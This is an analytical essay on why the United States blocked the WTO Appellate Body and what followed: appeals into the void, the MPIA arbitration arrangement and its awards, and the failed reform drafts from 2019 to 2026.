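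USTR's report complained that other members had brought 155 disputes against the United States, while no other member had faced even 100, and that up to 90% of the disputes against it had ended in a finding against it. But in Steinberg's count for the early WTO years, panels and the Appellate Body found against defendants about as often, whoever they were. Governments rarely go to the expense of litigating a weak complaint, so defendants usually lose. The United States did well as a complainant for the same reason. The *Economic Report of the President* for 2018, written by Trump's own advisers, put its success rate in cases it had brought at about 86%, slightly above the global average of about 84%.

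The figures show that the United States was sued more than any other member, partly because it used trade remedies heavily and kept zeroing after losing cases over it. They do not show that the Appellate Body was biased against the United States. For an American steel producer, however, an unwelcome rule was just as bad whether the court enforcing it was fair or biased.

Losses in trade-remedy cases do not fully explain the blockade. American objections went beyond trade remedies. RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* names the rulings against cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees, both of which Brazil won. By 2019 the United States had also stopped zeroing in most of its calculations and had just defended its findings on Chinese public bodies, but it kept blocking appointments. The European Union, which lost the first zeroing case, wants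 the Appellate Body back despite its own defeats.

### Competition with China

The rulings on public bodies and double duties limited the American response to Chinese subsidies, and trade officials still fault the WTO over Chinese trade. Jamieson Greer, the current US Trade Representative, wrote in April 2026 that the WTO "was of no use during the first 'China shock'", the surge of Chinese imports that hurt American manufacturers (dpa-AFX, *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR*, 2026).

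Greer's complaint that the WTO did too little about China, though, in one respect contradicts the charge of overreach. The agreements contain few rules on state-led economies, so an Appellate Body that supplied them would have been filling far larger gaps than it did with zeroing. A tribunal that strictly followed the text could have left American duties alone, as the United States wanted, but it could not have disciplined Chinese policy, as some American officials also wanted.

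The timing also shows that China can't explain where the grievance came from. The US grievances over safeguards and zeroing arose mainly from complaints by countries other than China, and Senator Dole proposed his commission to review WTO decisions six years before China joined. China probably does explain why the issue grew in importance and why Democrats and Republicans have both kept the blockade in place.

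### No way to correct a ruling

The failed negotiations over zeroing and WTO members' unused power to adopt treaty interpretations fit the view that the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body because it had no other way to deal with the tribunal's rulings.

WTO members are also still deadlocked on matters unrelated to judges. In March 2026 a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, in place since 1998, lapsed because members could not agree to extend it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States and 24 other sponsors had wanted to make the ban permanent.

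The other governments in those talks would probably have outvoted the United States on zeroing if the WTO had voted, so "deadlock" is a misleading word for what happened. A working legislature would have given the United States a hearing, and possibly a compromise, but not the rule it wanted. Other members also had no way to correct rulings, yet they did not block appointments. The deadlock explanation is most useful for explaining why grievances built up for twenty years without an outlet and why they eventually led to blocked appointments. The consensus rule that prevented the United States from changing a ruling also allowed it to stop judges from being replaced.

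### Dislike of any binding court

American statements have moved in this direction. In April 2026 the USTR delegation called the limits on dispute settlement vital to sovereignty because they ensure that the United States is not subject to rules Congress has not approved. American practice is consistent with these statements. At the November 2026 meeting the United States opposed Brazil's request for a panel on duties of 25% and 12.5%, which the United States had imposed after its own investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. American threats of unilateral action under the same statute had alarmed other governments before 1995.

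The sovereignty argument is weaker than it sounds, because a WTO ruling does not change American law. In 2001 the Appellate Body ruled against part of the American anti-dumping statute in a dispute over Japanese steel, and Congress has not fully complied. The government keeps reporting to the DSB that it will confer with Congress, and its April 2026 report was the 269th addendum. Japan may ask for permission to retaliate, which is a real cost, but nobody can force the United States to change the statute.

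The United States has also used the WTO's dispute system heavily, which it would have had little reason to do if it disliked all binding courts. It helped to design the system in the Uruguay Round. According to the Mail & Guardian, it has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, compared with 114 from the European Union. Nearly all of the American complaints date from before the Appellate Body stopped working, which suggests that attitudes have hardened since, but they rule out a constant aversion. The United States continues to press other governments to obey rulings it has won. In April 2026 it told the DSB that it was still concerned about Indonesia's compliance in a dispute over farm imports, and that it expected a bilateral agreement signed in February to resolve this.

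On 10 December 2019, the day the terms of the Appellate Body's American and Indian members expired, the United States signed a protocol with Canada and Mexico that made it harder for a government to block a panel under their new trade agreement. House Democrats had demanded the change, mainly so that the United States could enforce labour rules against Mexico. Those panels have no appeals tribunal above them and no permanent members, and their rulings do not bind the WTO's 166 members. The United States evidently accepted binding decisions on particular disputes, but objected to a permanent body whose reasoning accumulated into law that it could not change.

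That distinction also helps to explain why the blockade has lasted. Without a working Appellate Body, the United States can still file complaints and take part in panels, and it can stop an unwelcome panel report by appealing. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked the proposal for the 95th time and, at around the same time, appealed a panel's ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act. Other governments can use appeals to stop panel reports that favor the United States, but because it has faced more complaints than it has brought, it has less reason than most to end the blockade.

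## Appeals filed after the Appellate Body stopped working

The United States filed an appeal on 18 December 2019, eight days after the Appellate Body lost the ability to hear one. Other governments soon did the same. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. When a government that has lost before a panel appeals to a tribunal that cannot hear the case, the panel's ruling never takes effect.

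### How an appeal stops a ruling

Suppose the panel in the steel duty example finds the duty unlawful. The DSB would normally adopt the report within 60 days, so the importing government files a notice of appeal first. Under Article 16.4, the DSB must then wait until the appeal is complete. While the Appellate Body has no members, the appeal cannot be completed and nobody tests whether it has any merit. Until the DSB adopts the report, the importing government has no duty to comply and no deadline, and the exporting government cannot ask for permission to retaliate. If the exporting government retaliates anyway, it would itself violate Article 23.

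Nor does the importer pay for the delay later, because WTO remedies generally do not compensate for past harm.

Appeals into the void favour the government defending its measures. A complainant that loses gains little by appealing, because nobody can reverse the panel. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 18 appeals into the void against panel reports issued from 2020 to 2022, and defending governments filed 17 of them. The exception was China, which appealed a report on its complaint about American safeguard duties on solar cells.

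### Rulings that never took effect

The American appeal of December 2019 was in DS436, an Indian complaint about countervailing duties on hot-rolled steel. India had won part of the original case in 2014, and a second panel then found that the United States had not fully complied. The appeal blocked only the second report, but India needed that report to show that it was entitled to retaliate. The United States told the DSB that it would talk to India about a way forward. In June 2023, during a visit to Washington by India's prime minister, the two governments ended this dispute and five others by agreement, with the appeal still undecided.

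Indonesia's appeal in DS592 protected an industrial policy, a ban on nickel ore exports from January 2020 that was meant to make companies process the ore at home. The European Union, whose stainless steel producers use nickel, complained. A panel ruled against the ban on 30 November 2022, and Indonesia appealed on 8 December. According to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU had repeatedly invited Indonesia to accept arbitration in place of an appeal, either through the MPIA, the substitute procedure among willing members, or through a bilateral agreement.

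Three years later the two sides changed places. In DS616 a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel, partly because the EU had treated support from China as an Indonesian subsidy. The EU appealed on 21 November 2025, and Indonesia filed its own appeal six days later. Indonesia complained that the EU had not offered arbitration in that dispute. The EU answered that Indonesia had turned down its earlier offers, and that the right to a working appeal should benefit both parties. That is a fair reply, but the appeal shows that the EU, a leading critic of appeals into the void, will file one when it thinks a panel has made a serious legal mistake.

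The largest legal question arose from the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that President Trump imposed in March 2018, citing national security. Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and lists the circumstances in which this applies, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long held that this wording leaves the judgement entirely to the government invoking it. In December 2022, panels ruling on complaints by China (DS544), Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye held that a panel may check whether one of the listed circumstances exists, and found that the tariffs were not a response to such an emergency.

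The panels' reading explains why the drafters included a list, since a list would restrain nobody if each government could decide for itself whether its action was on it. The United States replies that "which it considers" governs everything that follows, including the list. The Appellate Body had never ruled on the point, and an appeal would normally have settled it. The United States publicly rejected the rulings and appealed all four in January 2023, but the Appellate Body could no longer hear appeals, so the reports have no legal force and the question is still open.

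The EU had also complained about the steel tariffs, and the United States had complained about the EU's retaliation. According to *Dispute settlement* (2023), a chapter of the WTO's annual report, the two sides agreed to move both cases from panels to arbitration, withdraw the complaints as soon as an arbitrator was in place, and suspend the arbitration "immediately and indefinitely".

In February 2026 the United States appealed the panel ruling in DS623, which upheld Chinese claims against tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022. China told the DSB that the panel had assessed the case carefully and that China was disappointed by an appeal to a body that could not function. Kanth reports that the United States called the ruling a missed opportunity to address Chinese policies that it said were meant to dominate whole industries.

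The American appeal is easier to defend than it looks, because letting the DSB adopt the report would have bound the United States to a ruling that it thought wrong and had no means of correcting. At the same meeting, the EU said that the appeal in effect blocked the dispute, but also that the case showed why panels need review, because the GATT has only one Article XX (its list of general exceptions, such as measures to protect health), which is the same for everyone. But unlike Indonesia, which had no power to restore the Appellate Body, the United States could have let other members fill it at any time since 2017. It could also have offered China arbitration.

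### Why the counts of appeals differ

Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal affairs division, put the number of appeals into the void at 25 in September 2026, the Mail & Guardian reported. The WTO's annual report gives the same figure for 31 December 2022, but it counts all disputes with an appeal pending before the Appellate Body. Some of those appeals, such as Canada's over lumber duties and zeroing, were filed before December 2019, while the Appellate Body still had enough members to hear them, but it ran out of time.

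The figures can be roughly reconciled. Five of the 18 appeals Pahis counted concerned December 2022 reports that the losing government had not yet appealed by the end of the year. That leaves 13 pending appeals, or 14 with the Indian steel case, so about 11 of the WTO's 25 pending disputes were probably older.

Castro's number seems to cover only appeals filed after the Appellate Body stopped working. Pahis counted 18 of these, and the Indian steel case makes 19. India filed two more in 2023, against rulings that Japan and the EU had won over its tariffs on technology products. In January 2025, Panama appealed a ruling that Costa Rica had won over restrictions on fruit, dairy products and meat, as Trade Law Daily reported. The WTO recorded four more appeals in the year to September 2026. This gives at least 26, slightly more than Castro's figure, which may leave out disputes that governments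 have since settled. Including the older, unfinished appeals would bring the count above 30.

Of the 18 appeals Pahis counts, the United States filed eight. One of these, filed in October 2020, challenged a ruling on American tariffs on Chinese goods (Stewart 2020, *WTO Dispute Settlement Body Meeting of October 26, 2020*). India filed three, and Indonesia, Korea, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, the EU, Pakistan and China filed one each. The tactic that the American blockade made possible therefore spread well beyond the United States, and Panama's dispute with Costa Rica shows that small countries use it against each other.

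### What happened to panel reports

Governments appealed about 90% of the last 105 panel reports before 2019, according to a count that Pahis cites, and 20 of the 25 (80%) issued from 2020 to 2022. Before 2019, an appeal usually led to a final ruling within months or a few years. Of the 20 later appeals, 18 went to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear them, and only two went to arbitrators.

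Governments appealed less often when the parties had agreed beforehand to arbitrate any appeal. A party appealed into the void in 18 of the 22 disputes outside the MPIA, while the losing government appealed in only two of the five disputes covered by an arbitration agreement. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that many governments appeal into the void because they run no risk of losing, and accept the panel's ruling if the alternative is an appeal they might lose.

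Over the year to September 2026 the WTO recorded four appeals into the void, three resolutions and three settlements. If these ten cases are comparable with the earlier ones, the share appealed into the void fell from 72% to 40%. But ten cases is a small sample, and "settlement" covers anything from full compliance to a complainant giving up. Qatar, for example, won an intellectual property ruling against Saudi Arabia, and Saudi Arabia appealed it into the void. In April 2022 Qatar agreed to end the dispute and not seek adoption of the report. Relations between the two governments had recovered by then, which probably mattered more than the law.

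### Fewer complaints

The WTO's annual counts, together with the dispute numbers it assigned after 2022, show how many new complaints governments brought.

| Period | New disputes | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 324 | 32 |
| 2005–2017 | 211 | 16 |
| 2018–2019 | 58 | 29 |
| 2020–2022 | 22 | 7 |
| 2023–2025 | 29 | 10 |

Complaints filed at the WTO fell by a little more than half after 2019 compared with 2005 to 2017, and have since recovered part of the way. Pahis puts the drop at about two-thirds by comparing the seven a year after 2019 with an average of 24 over the preceding 25 years. That overstates the effect of the blockade because those 25 years include the WTO's unusually busy first decade and the burst of complaints set off by the 2018 tariffs.

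Bown and Mavroidis (2024) argue in *Things Have Changed* that disputes declined partly because the possibility of an appeal into the void discourages complainants. They call 2022 the year with the fewest disputes ever, although the WTO lists eight that year and only five in 2020. Their explanation is plausible, but the pandemic also began in 2020, and governments that had just filed 58 complaints in two years may have had fewer left to bring.

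WTO members filed 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 in 2024, according to the WTO's annual report for 2026 (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). Six of the 2025 complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, and two were Chinese complaints against India, the first between those countries (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026). China filed them even though India had already appealed at least five panel reports to the non-functioning Appellate Body. By October 2026, governments had brought 55 cases since the Appellate Body stopped working (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

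### How governments adapted

Some governments promised each other not to appeal. In March 2019, while the Appellate Body still had three members, Indonesia and Vietnam agreed that, in a dispute over Indonesian steel safeguards, neither would appeal a later panel's report on compliance if the Appellate Body then had too few members to hear it. The DSB could then adopt the report, but nobody could correct the panel's mistakes. Before a ruling, both governments may want the other to be bound by it, but afterwards the loser has little reason to agree, so Pahis thinks promises made in advance are more useful than offers made during a dispute. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final for everyone.

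Other disputing governments ask the DSB to delay adopting the panel report. A panel circulated its report on Türkiye's restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles (DS629) on 28 July 2026. In November the two governments again asked for more time, and the DSB put off its decision until 17 December. In DS588, Taiwan's complaint about Indian tariffs on technology products, a panel reported in April 2023. By April 2026 the DSB had already postponed adoption eight times, according to Kanth. The DSB then postponed adoption again, to 27 October.

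The wording of these postponements preserves both sides' options. As USTR explained in the Indian case, the DSB agrees to consider the report later under negative consensus, unless a party appeals first. The complainant can still ask for adoption, the defendant can still appeal into the void, and neither has to act while they negotiate. This is probably better for the complainant than an appeal, which would leave it with no prospect of adoption, but a three-year postponement also lets the defendant keep its disputed tariff for that time.

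The European Union went further and changed its own law. Since February 2021, Regulation 2021/167 has allowed it to impose trade sanctions after winning before a panel if the other government files an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear and will not agree to arbitrate it. Brazil passed a similar law in 2022. The EU argues that general international law permits countermeasures against a government that breaks its obligations and blocks the agreed means of deciding the matter. The obvious objection is that Article 23 makes no exception for a blocked appeal.

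The EU has the stronger argument on fairness, since it acts only after an independent panel has ruled, and only against a government that has refused another way to appeal. The objection is stronger on the treaty text, because an unadopted panel report has no legal force. A government that relies on one is still deciding for itself that a breach has occurred, even if it has better evidence than usual. In July 2023 the European Commission asked businesses about using the regulation against Indonesia's nickel ban, but sanctions do not appear to have followed. The EU was still describing the dispute as blocked in February 2026.

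### Whether the system still works

Robert Howse, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* in 2023 that the blockade had done less damage than most commentators thought. Governments kept bringing complaints, and panels kept following the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, which the parties rarely asked them not to do. Howse cites the dispute over Mexican avocados in Costa Rica, where the panel summarised the Appellate Body's approach to reviewing food safety measures and then applied it. This disappointed critics who had hoped the blockade would free panels from those rulings.

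Howse also warns against nostalgia. The European Community kept its restrictions on hormone-treated beef and its banana rules for years despite authorised retaliation. Antigua won the right to suspend American intellectual property rights in a dispute over internet gambling, but never found a way to use it. Most world trade still takes place under WTO tariff commitments that nobody is litigating. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, made a similar case, calling it a "myth" that the system was not functioning, The Jakarta Post reports, though she conceded that people were right to worry about appeals into the void.

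The EU's view that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding resolution of disputes describes enforcement more accurately. The beef and banana cases show that a determined government could always refuse to comply, but the winners in those cases could lawfully raise tariffs in response. A government that wins a panel ruling today has no such right if the loser appeals. Howse's evidence mostly concerns the continuity of legal interpretation, and there he is persuasive up to 2023. Since then, the EU has told the DSB that it does not find the panel's reasoning in DS616 persuasive and does not expect other panels to rely on it. Panels may find it harder to agree on new questions, such as subsidies paid by a third country, because there is no Appellate Body ruling to follow.

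The steady filing of complaints is weaker evidence than it seems for either view. Fourteen of the 22 complaints from 2020 to 2022 involved at least one government outside the MPIA, so those complainants went ahead knowing the other side might be able to block the result. Even without enforcement, a complaint can embarrass a government, give a minister something to show an angry industry, or start a negotiation.

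The counts also omit complaints that governments decided not to bring. Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, draws on earlier research to describe WTO litigation as selective enforcement. Governments file when an organised industry wants them to and when they expect a result that justifies litigating, so even before 2019 the number of disputes was a poor measure of the number of violations. She expects the loss of appeals to make governments more selective and more dependent on bilateral power. The American tariffs of 2025 covered goods from most of the WTO's members but led to only six complaints. Many of the governments that did not complain were negotiating with Washington instead, and some may have feared retaliation or doubted that a panel ruling would change anything. The filing record is not enough to separate these motives, or to count the governments that have adopted subsidies,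 export bans or tariffs they would have avoided if they had expected a final ruling against them.

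## Replacements: the interim appeal arrangement and the reform drafts

In April 2020, 19 WTO members, including the European Union and China, created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised not to appeal into the void against one another and to use arbitrators for the appeals that the Appellate Body could no longer hear. Meanwhile, the whole membership negotiated over how to repair the system, and produced several drafts but no agreement. The arrangement and the drafts are good evidence of which limits governments would put on an interpreter if they could design one again.

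### How the interim arrangement works

The MPIA relies on Article 25 of the DSU, which provides for voluntary arbitration. The arbitrators notify the award to the DSB, where any member may comment on it, but the award binds the parties without a vote, so the losing government cannot block it. The usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. Pauwelyn, one of the three arbitrators in the MPIA's first case, only describes the procedure, step by step, in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (2023).

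Joining the interim appeal arrangement is a political commitment. When the DSB sets up a panel in a dispute between two participants, they have 60 days to sign an arbitration agreement for that dispute. Some scholars had doubted that governments would sign once they faced a real case, but by March 2023 participants had signed in all eight disputes in which the 60 days had run out.

The agreement lets either government stop the panel report before it reaches the DSB. The panel first gives its final report to the two governments alone. Until 10 days before the panel is due to circulate the report to all members, either government can ask it to suspend its work, which it must do. Either government then has 20 days to appeal to the arbitrators. Since the panel has not circulated its report, the DSB's 60-day period for adopting it does not begin.

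Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, decide each appeal. Each participant may nominate one candidate, and the participants choose the ten by consensus. One participant could therefore block every new name, as the United States did to empty the Appellate Body. So far the participants have avoided a deadlock. They kept the original ten in 2022 and agreed on a partly new pool in May 2025, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*.

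Two of the rules address American complaints about late reports and advisory opinions. The arbitrators have 90 days to issue an award, and they may "only address those issues that are necessary for the resolution of the dispute" and that the parties have raised. They may also propose that the parties drop claims about a panel's fact-finding. Before the first appeal, the pool wrote to both governments suggesting that each main submission be limited to 27,000 words or 40% of the panel report's length, whichever was greater. It also asked any government that wanted to challenge the panel's handling of the facts to explain how the challenge could change the result. Colombia, which appealed, made no such challenge.

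The Brussels Times reported that Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the MPIA to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade. The member total counts the EU and each of its 27 states separately. The trade share probably overstates the arrangement's coverage, because the MPIA applies only to disputes between participants. If participants traded with every economy in proportion to its share of world trade, only about 36% of world trade would be between two of them. Kanth's April 2026 list of participants does not include the United States, India, Indonesia or Korea, which filed 13 of the 18 appeals into the void that Pahis counted. Participants can still appeal into the void against outsiders, and some have.

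### Two awards with interpretations that changed nothing

The first appeal arbitration after 2019 took place outside the MPIA. It concerned a rule under which Türkiye's social security agency reimbursed pharmacies for certain foreign medicines only if the producers promised to move production to Türkiye. The EU challenged the rule and won before a panel. Türkiye had not joined the MPIA and could have blocked the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, but in March 2022 it agreed with the EU to arbitrate any appeal. On the same day, they made a matching agreement for a dispute that the EU had lost over its steel safeguards. Each government already knew both results, so each could protect its own victory by giving up the chance to block the other's. A losing government with no such victory to protect has much less reason to agree.

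In *Türkiye – Pharmaceutical Products* (2022), the arbitrators interpreted a GATT exception that lets governments favour domestic goods in "procurement by governmental agencies of products purchased for governmental purposes". The panel had held that a government agency must itself buy the products, which was consistent with earlier Appellate Body reports. The arbitrators disagreed. They reasoned that "by governmental agencies" describes the procurement, not the purchase, so an agency could procure goods that somebody else bought. Türkiye still lost, because the arbitrators found that its agency never owned, held or controlled the medicines and so had not procured them.

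The MPIA issued its first award in December 2022. In *Colombia – Frozen Fries*, the EU challenged anti-dumping duties on fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombia had opened its investigation based on an application that used British prices as the normal value, rather than prices in the three exporting countries. The Anti-Dumping Agreement permits this "where appropriate". Colombia said the phrase gave it a free choice, but the panel held that an authority must examine whether the choice is appropriate.

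To decide whether Colombia's reading was permissible, the arbitrators changed the Appellate Body's test under Article 17.6(ii). The Appellate Body first interpreted the text for itself and then asked whether it had found more than one meaning. The arbitrators started from the government's reading and asked whether someone applying the customary rules "could have reached" it, even if the arbitrators would have chosen another. They reasoned that treaty interpretation "is not an exact science" and that two competent people can reach different answers, each with good arguments. Colombia's reading still failed, because "where appropriate" qualifies prices in third countries but not domestic prices. The arbitrators upheld three of the panel's findings and reversed one.

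This was close to the reading of Article 17.6(ii) that the United States had demanded for years. Under it, the Commerce Department would have had to show only that a careful interpreter could read the agreement to permit zeroing. The five panels that disagreed with the Appellate Body would have been good evidence of that. The department might still have lost on average-to-average comparisons, where the text refers to "all" comparable transactions. As Pahis notes, a deferential test does not guarantee that a particular reading will pass.

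The first of Pahis's two main objections to the award is about the text. Article 17.6(ii) tells a panel to interpret the agreement and then refers to what "the panel finds", which suggests that the panel's own interpretation comes first. He adds that the arbitrators in effect followed the same order, since they settled what "where appropriate" meant before they rejected Colombia's reading. He suggests that the clause could instead limit appeals, so that arbitrators would check only whether the panel had looked for permissible readings, as required.

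His second objection applies to both awards, because neither new interpretation affected the result. The arbitrators could have written that Colombia and Türkiye would lose on either view. By the American definition, both passages were advisory opinions, which the rules were meant to prevent.

Each award has a reasonable defence. Colombia and the EU agreed that Article 17.6 had to guide the arbitrators, who could not easily apply a standard of review without deciding what it required. Türkiye had appealed the panel's definition of procurement, and Zhou, a scholar Pahis quotes, thought the arbitrators' clarification was well within the bounds of the dispute. But the rule requires issues to be both raised and necessary, and Pahis's alternative would have taken only a few sentences. The arbitrators seem to have wanted to correct the law, although in a direction the United States favoured.

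### An implied duty in the dispute over Chinese injunctions

The second MPIA award, in July 2025, went in the other direction. It concerned anti-suit injunctions, which are court orders that forbid someone to start or continue a lawsuit elsewhere. Chinese courts had issued them against European owners of telecommunications patents, stopping the owners from enforcing their patents abroad while a Chinese case was under way. The EU complained under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property.

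A panel had ruled partly for China. The EU appealed in April 2025, and on 21 July the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point, according to Observador's *Organização Mundial do Comércio dá razão à União Europeia* (2025). They held that members must carry out TRIPS without undermining other members' systems for protecting intellectual property in their own territories. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, describes this as a duty that the relevant provisions "imply". China had to change its practice or face retaliation.

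The argument for the duty is that a European patent is worth little if a court in another country can stop its owner from using it in Europe, so a government that issues such orders defeats the protection the other members agreed to provide. The argument against it is that patents are territorial, and a promise to protect them at home does not obviously cover what happens to them abroad. *Some MPIA Updates* (2025), a trade law blog post, calls parts of the case technical and complex and invites readers to say whether the panel or the arbitrators had the better reasoning.

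Whichever view is right, the arbitrators filled a gap in a way that left China with an obligation the panel had not found in the text. The restriction to necessary issues could not have stopped them, because they had to answer this question to resolve the dispute. The restriction reduces the number of questions an interpreter answers without limiting how boldly the interpreter answers the rest.

### Whether the arbitrators were more restrained

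The appeal arbitrations plainly differed from Appellate Body appeals in procedure. The *Frozen Fries* award took 74 days and the Turkish award took 90. By Pauwelyn's figures, the Appellate Body's last 20 appeals took 360 days on average, and it had not issued a report within 90 days since July 2014. The *Frozen Fries* award was 39 pages long, compared with an average of 112 for the Appellate Body's last ten reports, and it cited earlier Appellate Body reports about a third as often per page. *WTO Issues First Award Under MPIA* (2023), on the law firm Akin Gump's blog, praised the award's brevity and a new pre-hearing conference meant to narrow the issues.

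Some of this improvement comes from a lighter workload, since each group of arbitrators had a single case while the Appellate Body had a queue of appeals.

Two of the three awards gave governments more freedom than the panels had, through interpretations the arbitrators did not need to decide the cases. The third gave China an additional duty, through an interpretation that was needed to decide the case. The arbitrators were willing to depart from the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, which should please critics of precedent, but they still made law. Three awards are too few to establish a pattern, and different people decided them.

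The MPIA has been more successful at finishing disputes. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that arbitrators had resolved two appeals under the arrangement by March 2026, and that the Director-General thought its real achievement was the members' promise not to appeal "into the void" left by the Appellate Body. Compliance is slower. The WTO's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* reports that in October 2025, nearly three years after the *Frozen Fries* award, a panel found that Colombia had still not fully complied. Colombia disagreed but said it would comply, and the DSB adopted the report. Outside the MPIA, Colombia could have stopped the case by appealing that report.

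### What the reform texts have in common

In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, negotiated a draft decision that was the first attempt at a general repair, but the United States rejected it. In June 2022 ministers set a new deadline of 2024 for a working dispute system. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, began coordinating informal talks in February 2023. The United States circulated a paper on its objectives that July, but Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that it contained no proposals. It therefore offered no wording on the points the United States had complained about, such as precedent and deadlines.

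In February 2024 Molina produced a consolidated text. METI, Japan's trade ministry, says it is more than 40 pages long and drafted as a decision for ministers to adopt. Kinda Mohamadieh of Third World Network examined the text in detail in *Commentary on the Draft Text of the Informal Discussions* (Mohamadieh 2024).

| Subject | Walker draft (2019) | MPIA (2020) | Molina text (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
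| Deadlines | 90 days for an appeal, unless the parties agree to more | 90 days for an appeal | Time limits for panels that depend on how complex a case is |
| Advisory findings | Only issues that the parties raise, and only as far as necessary | The same | Focus on what is necessary; a panel may propose dropping claims |
| Standard of review | Follow Article 17.6(ii); treat the meaning of national law as a fact | Questions of law only | The complainant must show that the text contains the commitment |
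| Correcting an interpretation | Yearly meeting between members and the Appellate Body | Members may comment on an award in the DSB | Committees discuss reports and interpretations |
| The appeal itself | Keeps the Appellate Body | Arbitrators, for participants only | No text |

Governments easily agreed on deadlines and on avoiding unnecessary findings. Neither limit requires a government to give up a particular rule, so supporters and opponents of the ban on zeroing can both want shorter reports. Deadlines, at least, are also easy to check, although the Appellate Body broke one already in the DSU.

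Precedent was harder to resolve. Walker's draft stated that WTO rulings do not create precedent, but it also called consistency valuable and told panels to take earlier reports into account where they found them relevant. Panels would no longer have needed "cogent reasons" to depart from a ruling, but they could still have followed the Appellate Body every time, and a government could not have proved that a panel did so because it felt bound rather than because it agreed.

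Molina's text went furthest on gap-filling. It would have required a complaining government to "demonstrate the existence of a commitment in the text" that covered the conduct it objected to, and required adjudicators to find no breach if the government failed. In the steel duty example, where the agreement omits a step in the calculation, the exporter would have had to prove that the general requirement of fairness covers that step. If the arguments were evenly balanced, the importer would have won.

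Mohamadieh objects that this places a new burden on complainants. She also asks what a finding that no commitment exists would mean for other members' obligations under the same provision. Such a finding would reduce the rights of governments that took no part in the case, which the DSU forbids. The rule would also leave adjudicators to decide whether the text "encompasses" the conduct, which is the question they already disagree about. Under the rule, India could still have won the bed linen case by pointing to the word "all", but the EU would have had more trouble challenging Chinese injunctions, because it relied on a duty that the arbitrators found by implication.

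No text gave the members a usable way to reverse a ruling. Walker's draft offered an annual meeting but barred governments from discussing pending disputes there. Molina's text would have let committees discuss reports and the interpretations in them, but Lamp's account of the tuna dispute suggests that governments become guarded in committees when they expect adjudicators to use the record. Mohamadieh doubted that the new procedures would serve developing countries. India, Egypt and South Africa complained that delegations too small to attend the informal meetings could not follow or influence the drafting. Some of the resistance to reform therefore came from governments that wanted the Appellate Body back.

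### An appeal without an appeals tribunal

Kanth reported that by January 2024 Molina's draft ministerial decision was in its fourth version and still did not cover appeals or the Appellate Body. The consolidated text in February also omitted them. The WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reform* (2024) records that ministers meeting in Abu Dhabi took note of the work on 2 March and told officials to continue. The ministers named appeals and developing countries' access to the system as unresolved.

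Molina had by then lost his post. Trade β Blog dates the news to 21 February, a week after he presented the text. According to Kanth, his government recalled him, and unnamed sources allege that it did so because Washington had pressured Guatemala to end his work. If the allegation is true, the United States helped to stop a process that was giving it much of what it had asked for, though not in the form it wanted.

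Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, took over that spring. By December, her talks had included about 170 hours of technical meetings open to all members, according to eTrade for all's *General Council Chair welcomes “significant progress” in dispute settlement reform talks*. The talks produced the first draft wording on appeals, which would have let governments appeal only legal errors that, if established, would have a "material impact" on what the losing government had to do to comply. The draft would also have clarified how far appeal judges could review a panel's assessment of the facts, and given panels a better chance to correct mistakes before issuing a final report.

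Suppose a panel finds a steel duty unlawful because officials miscalculated dumping and failed to prove injury. The importing government appeals only the finding on the calculation. Even if it wins, it still has to remove the duty because of the injury finding, so the appeal would fail the test. Under the present DSU, the Appellate Body would have to address the appeal.

The test would have shortened some appeals, but appeal judges sometimes cannot know whether one point matters until they have decided another. In the Panama dispute, the findings on financial services became moot only after the Appellate Body had reversed the panel on whether the services were alike. The test also screens only the claims, not the reasoning used to decide them. Türkiye's appeal on procurement would probably have passed, because Türkiye would have had nothing to change if the exception had applied. The arbitrators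 could then have written the same unnecessary definition.

The draft did not settle who would hear these appeals. According to Third World Network, a report on the talks in November 2024 suggested that members were unlikely to restore the Appellate Body as part of the reform. Members missed their deadline in December, a month before Donald Trump returned to office. *WTO set for dispute system reform talks with Trump after deadline passes* (Palmer, 2024) noted that delegates had expected the setback for months and that Trump's return further complicated the talks.

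### Why the United States withheld support

In 2019 the United States objected that Walker's draft only restated the rules, and its reasons have since changed. It took part in the Molina and Dwarka-Canabady talks but did not propose an appeals procedure that it would accept. This makes it hard to tell whether any of the drafts failed because of their content.

In November 2025 the United States told the DSB that it was still considering whether a reformed system could advance American interests while preserving American sovereignty. By the following spring it doubted that reform was possible. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, quotes it as saying in May 2026 that governments had held "vastly different perspectives on the reforms that are needed".

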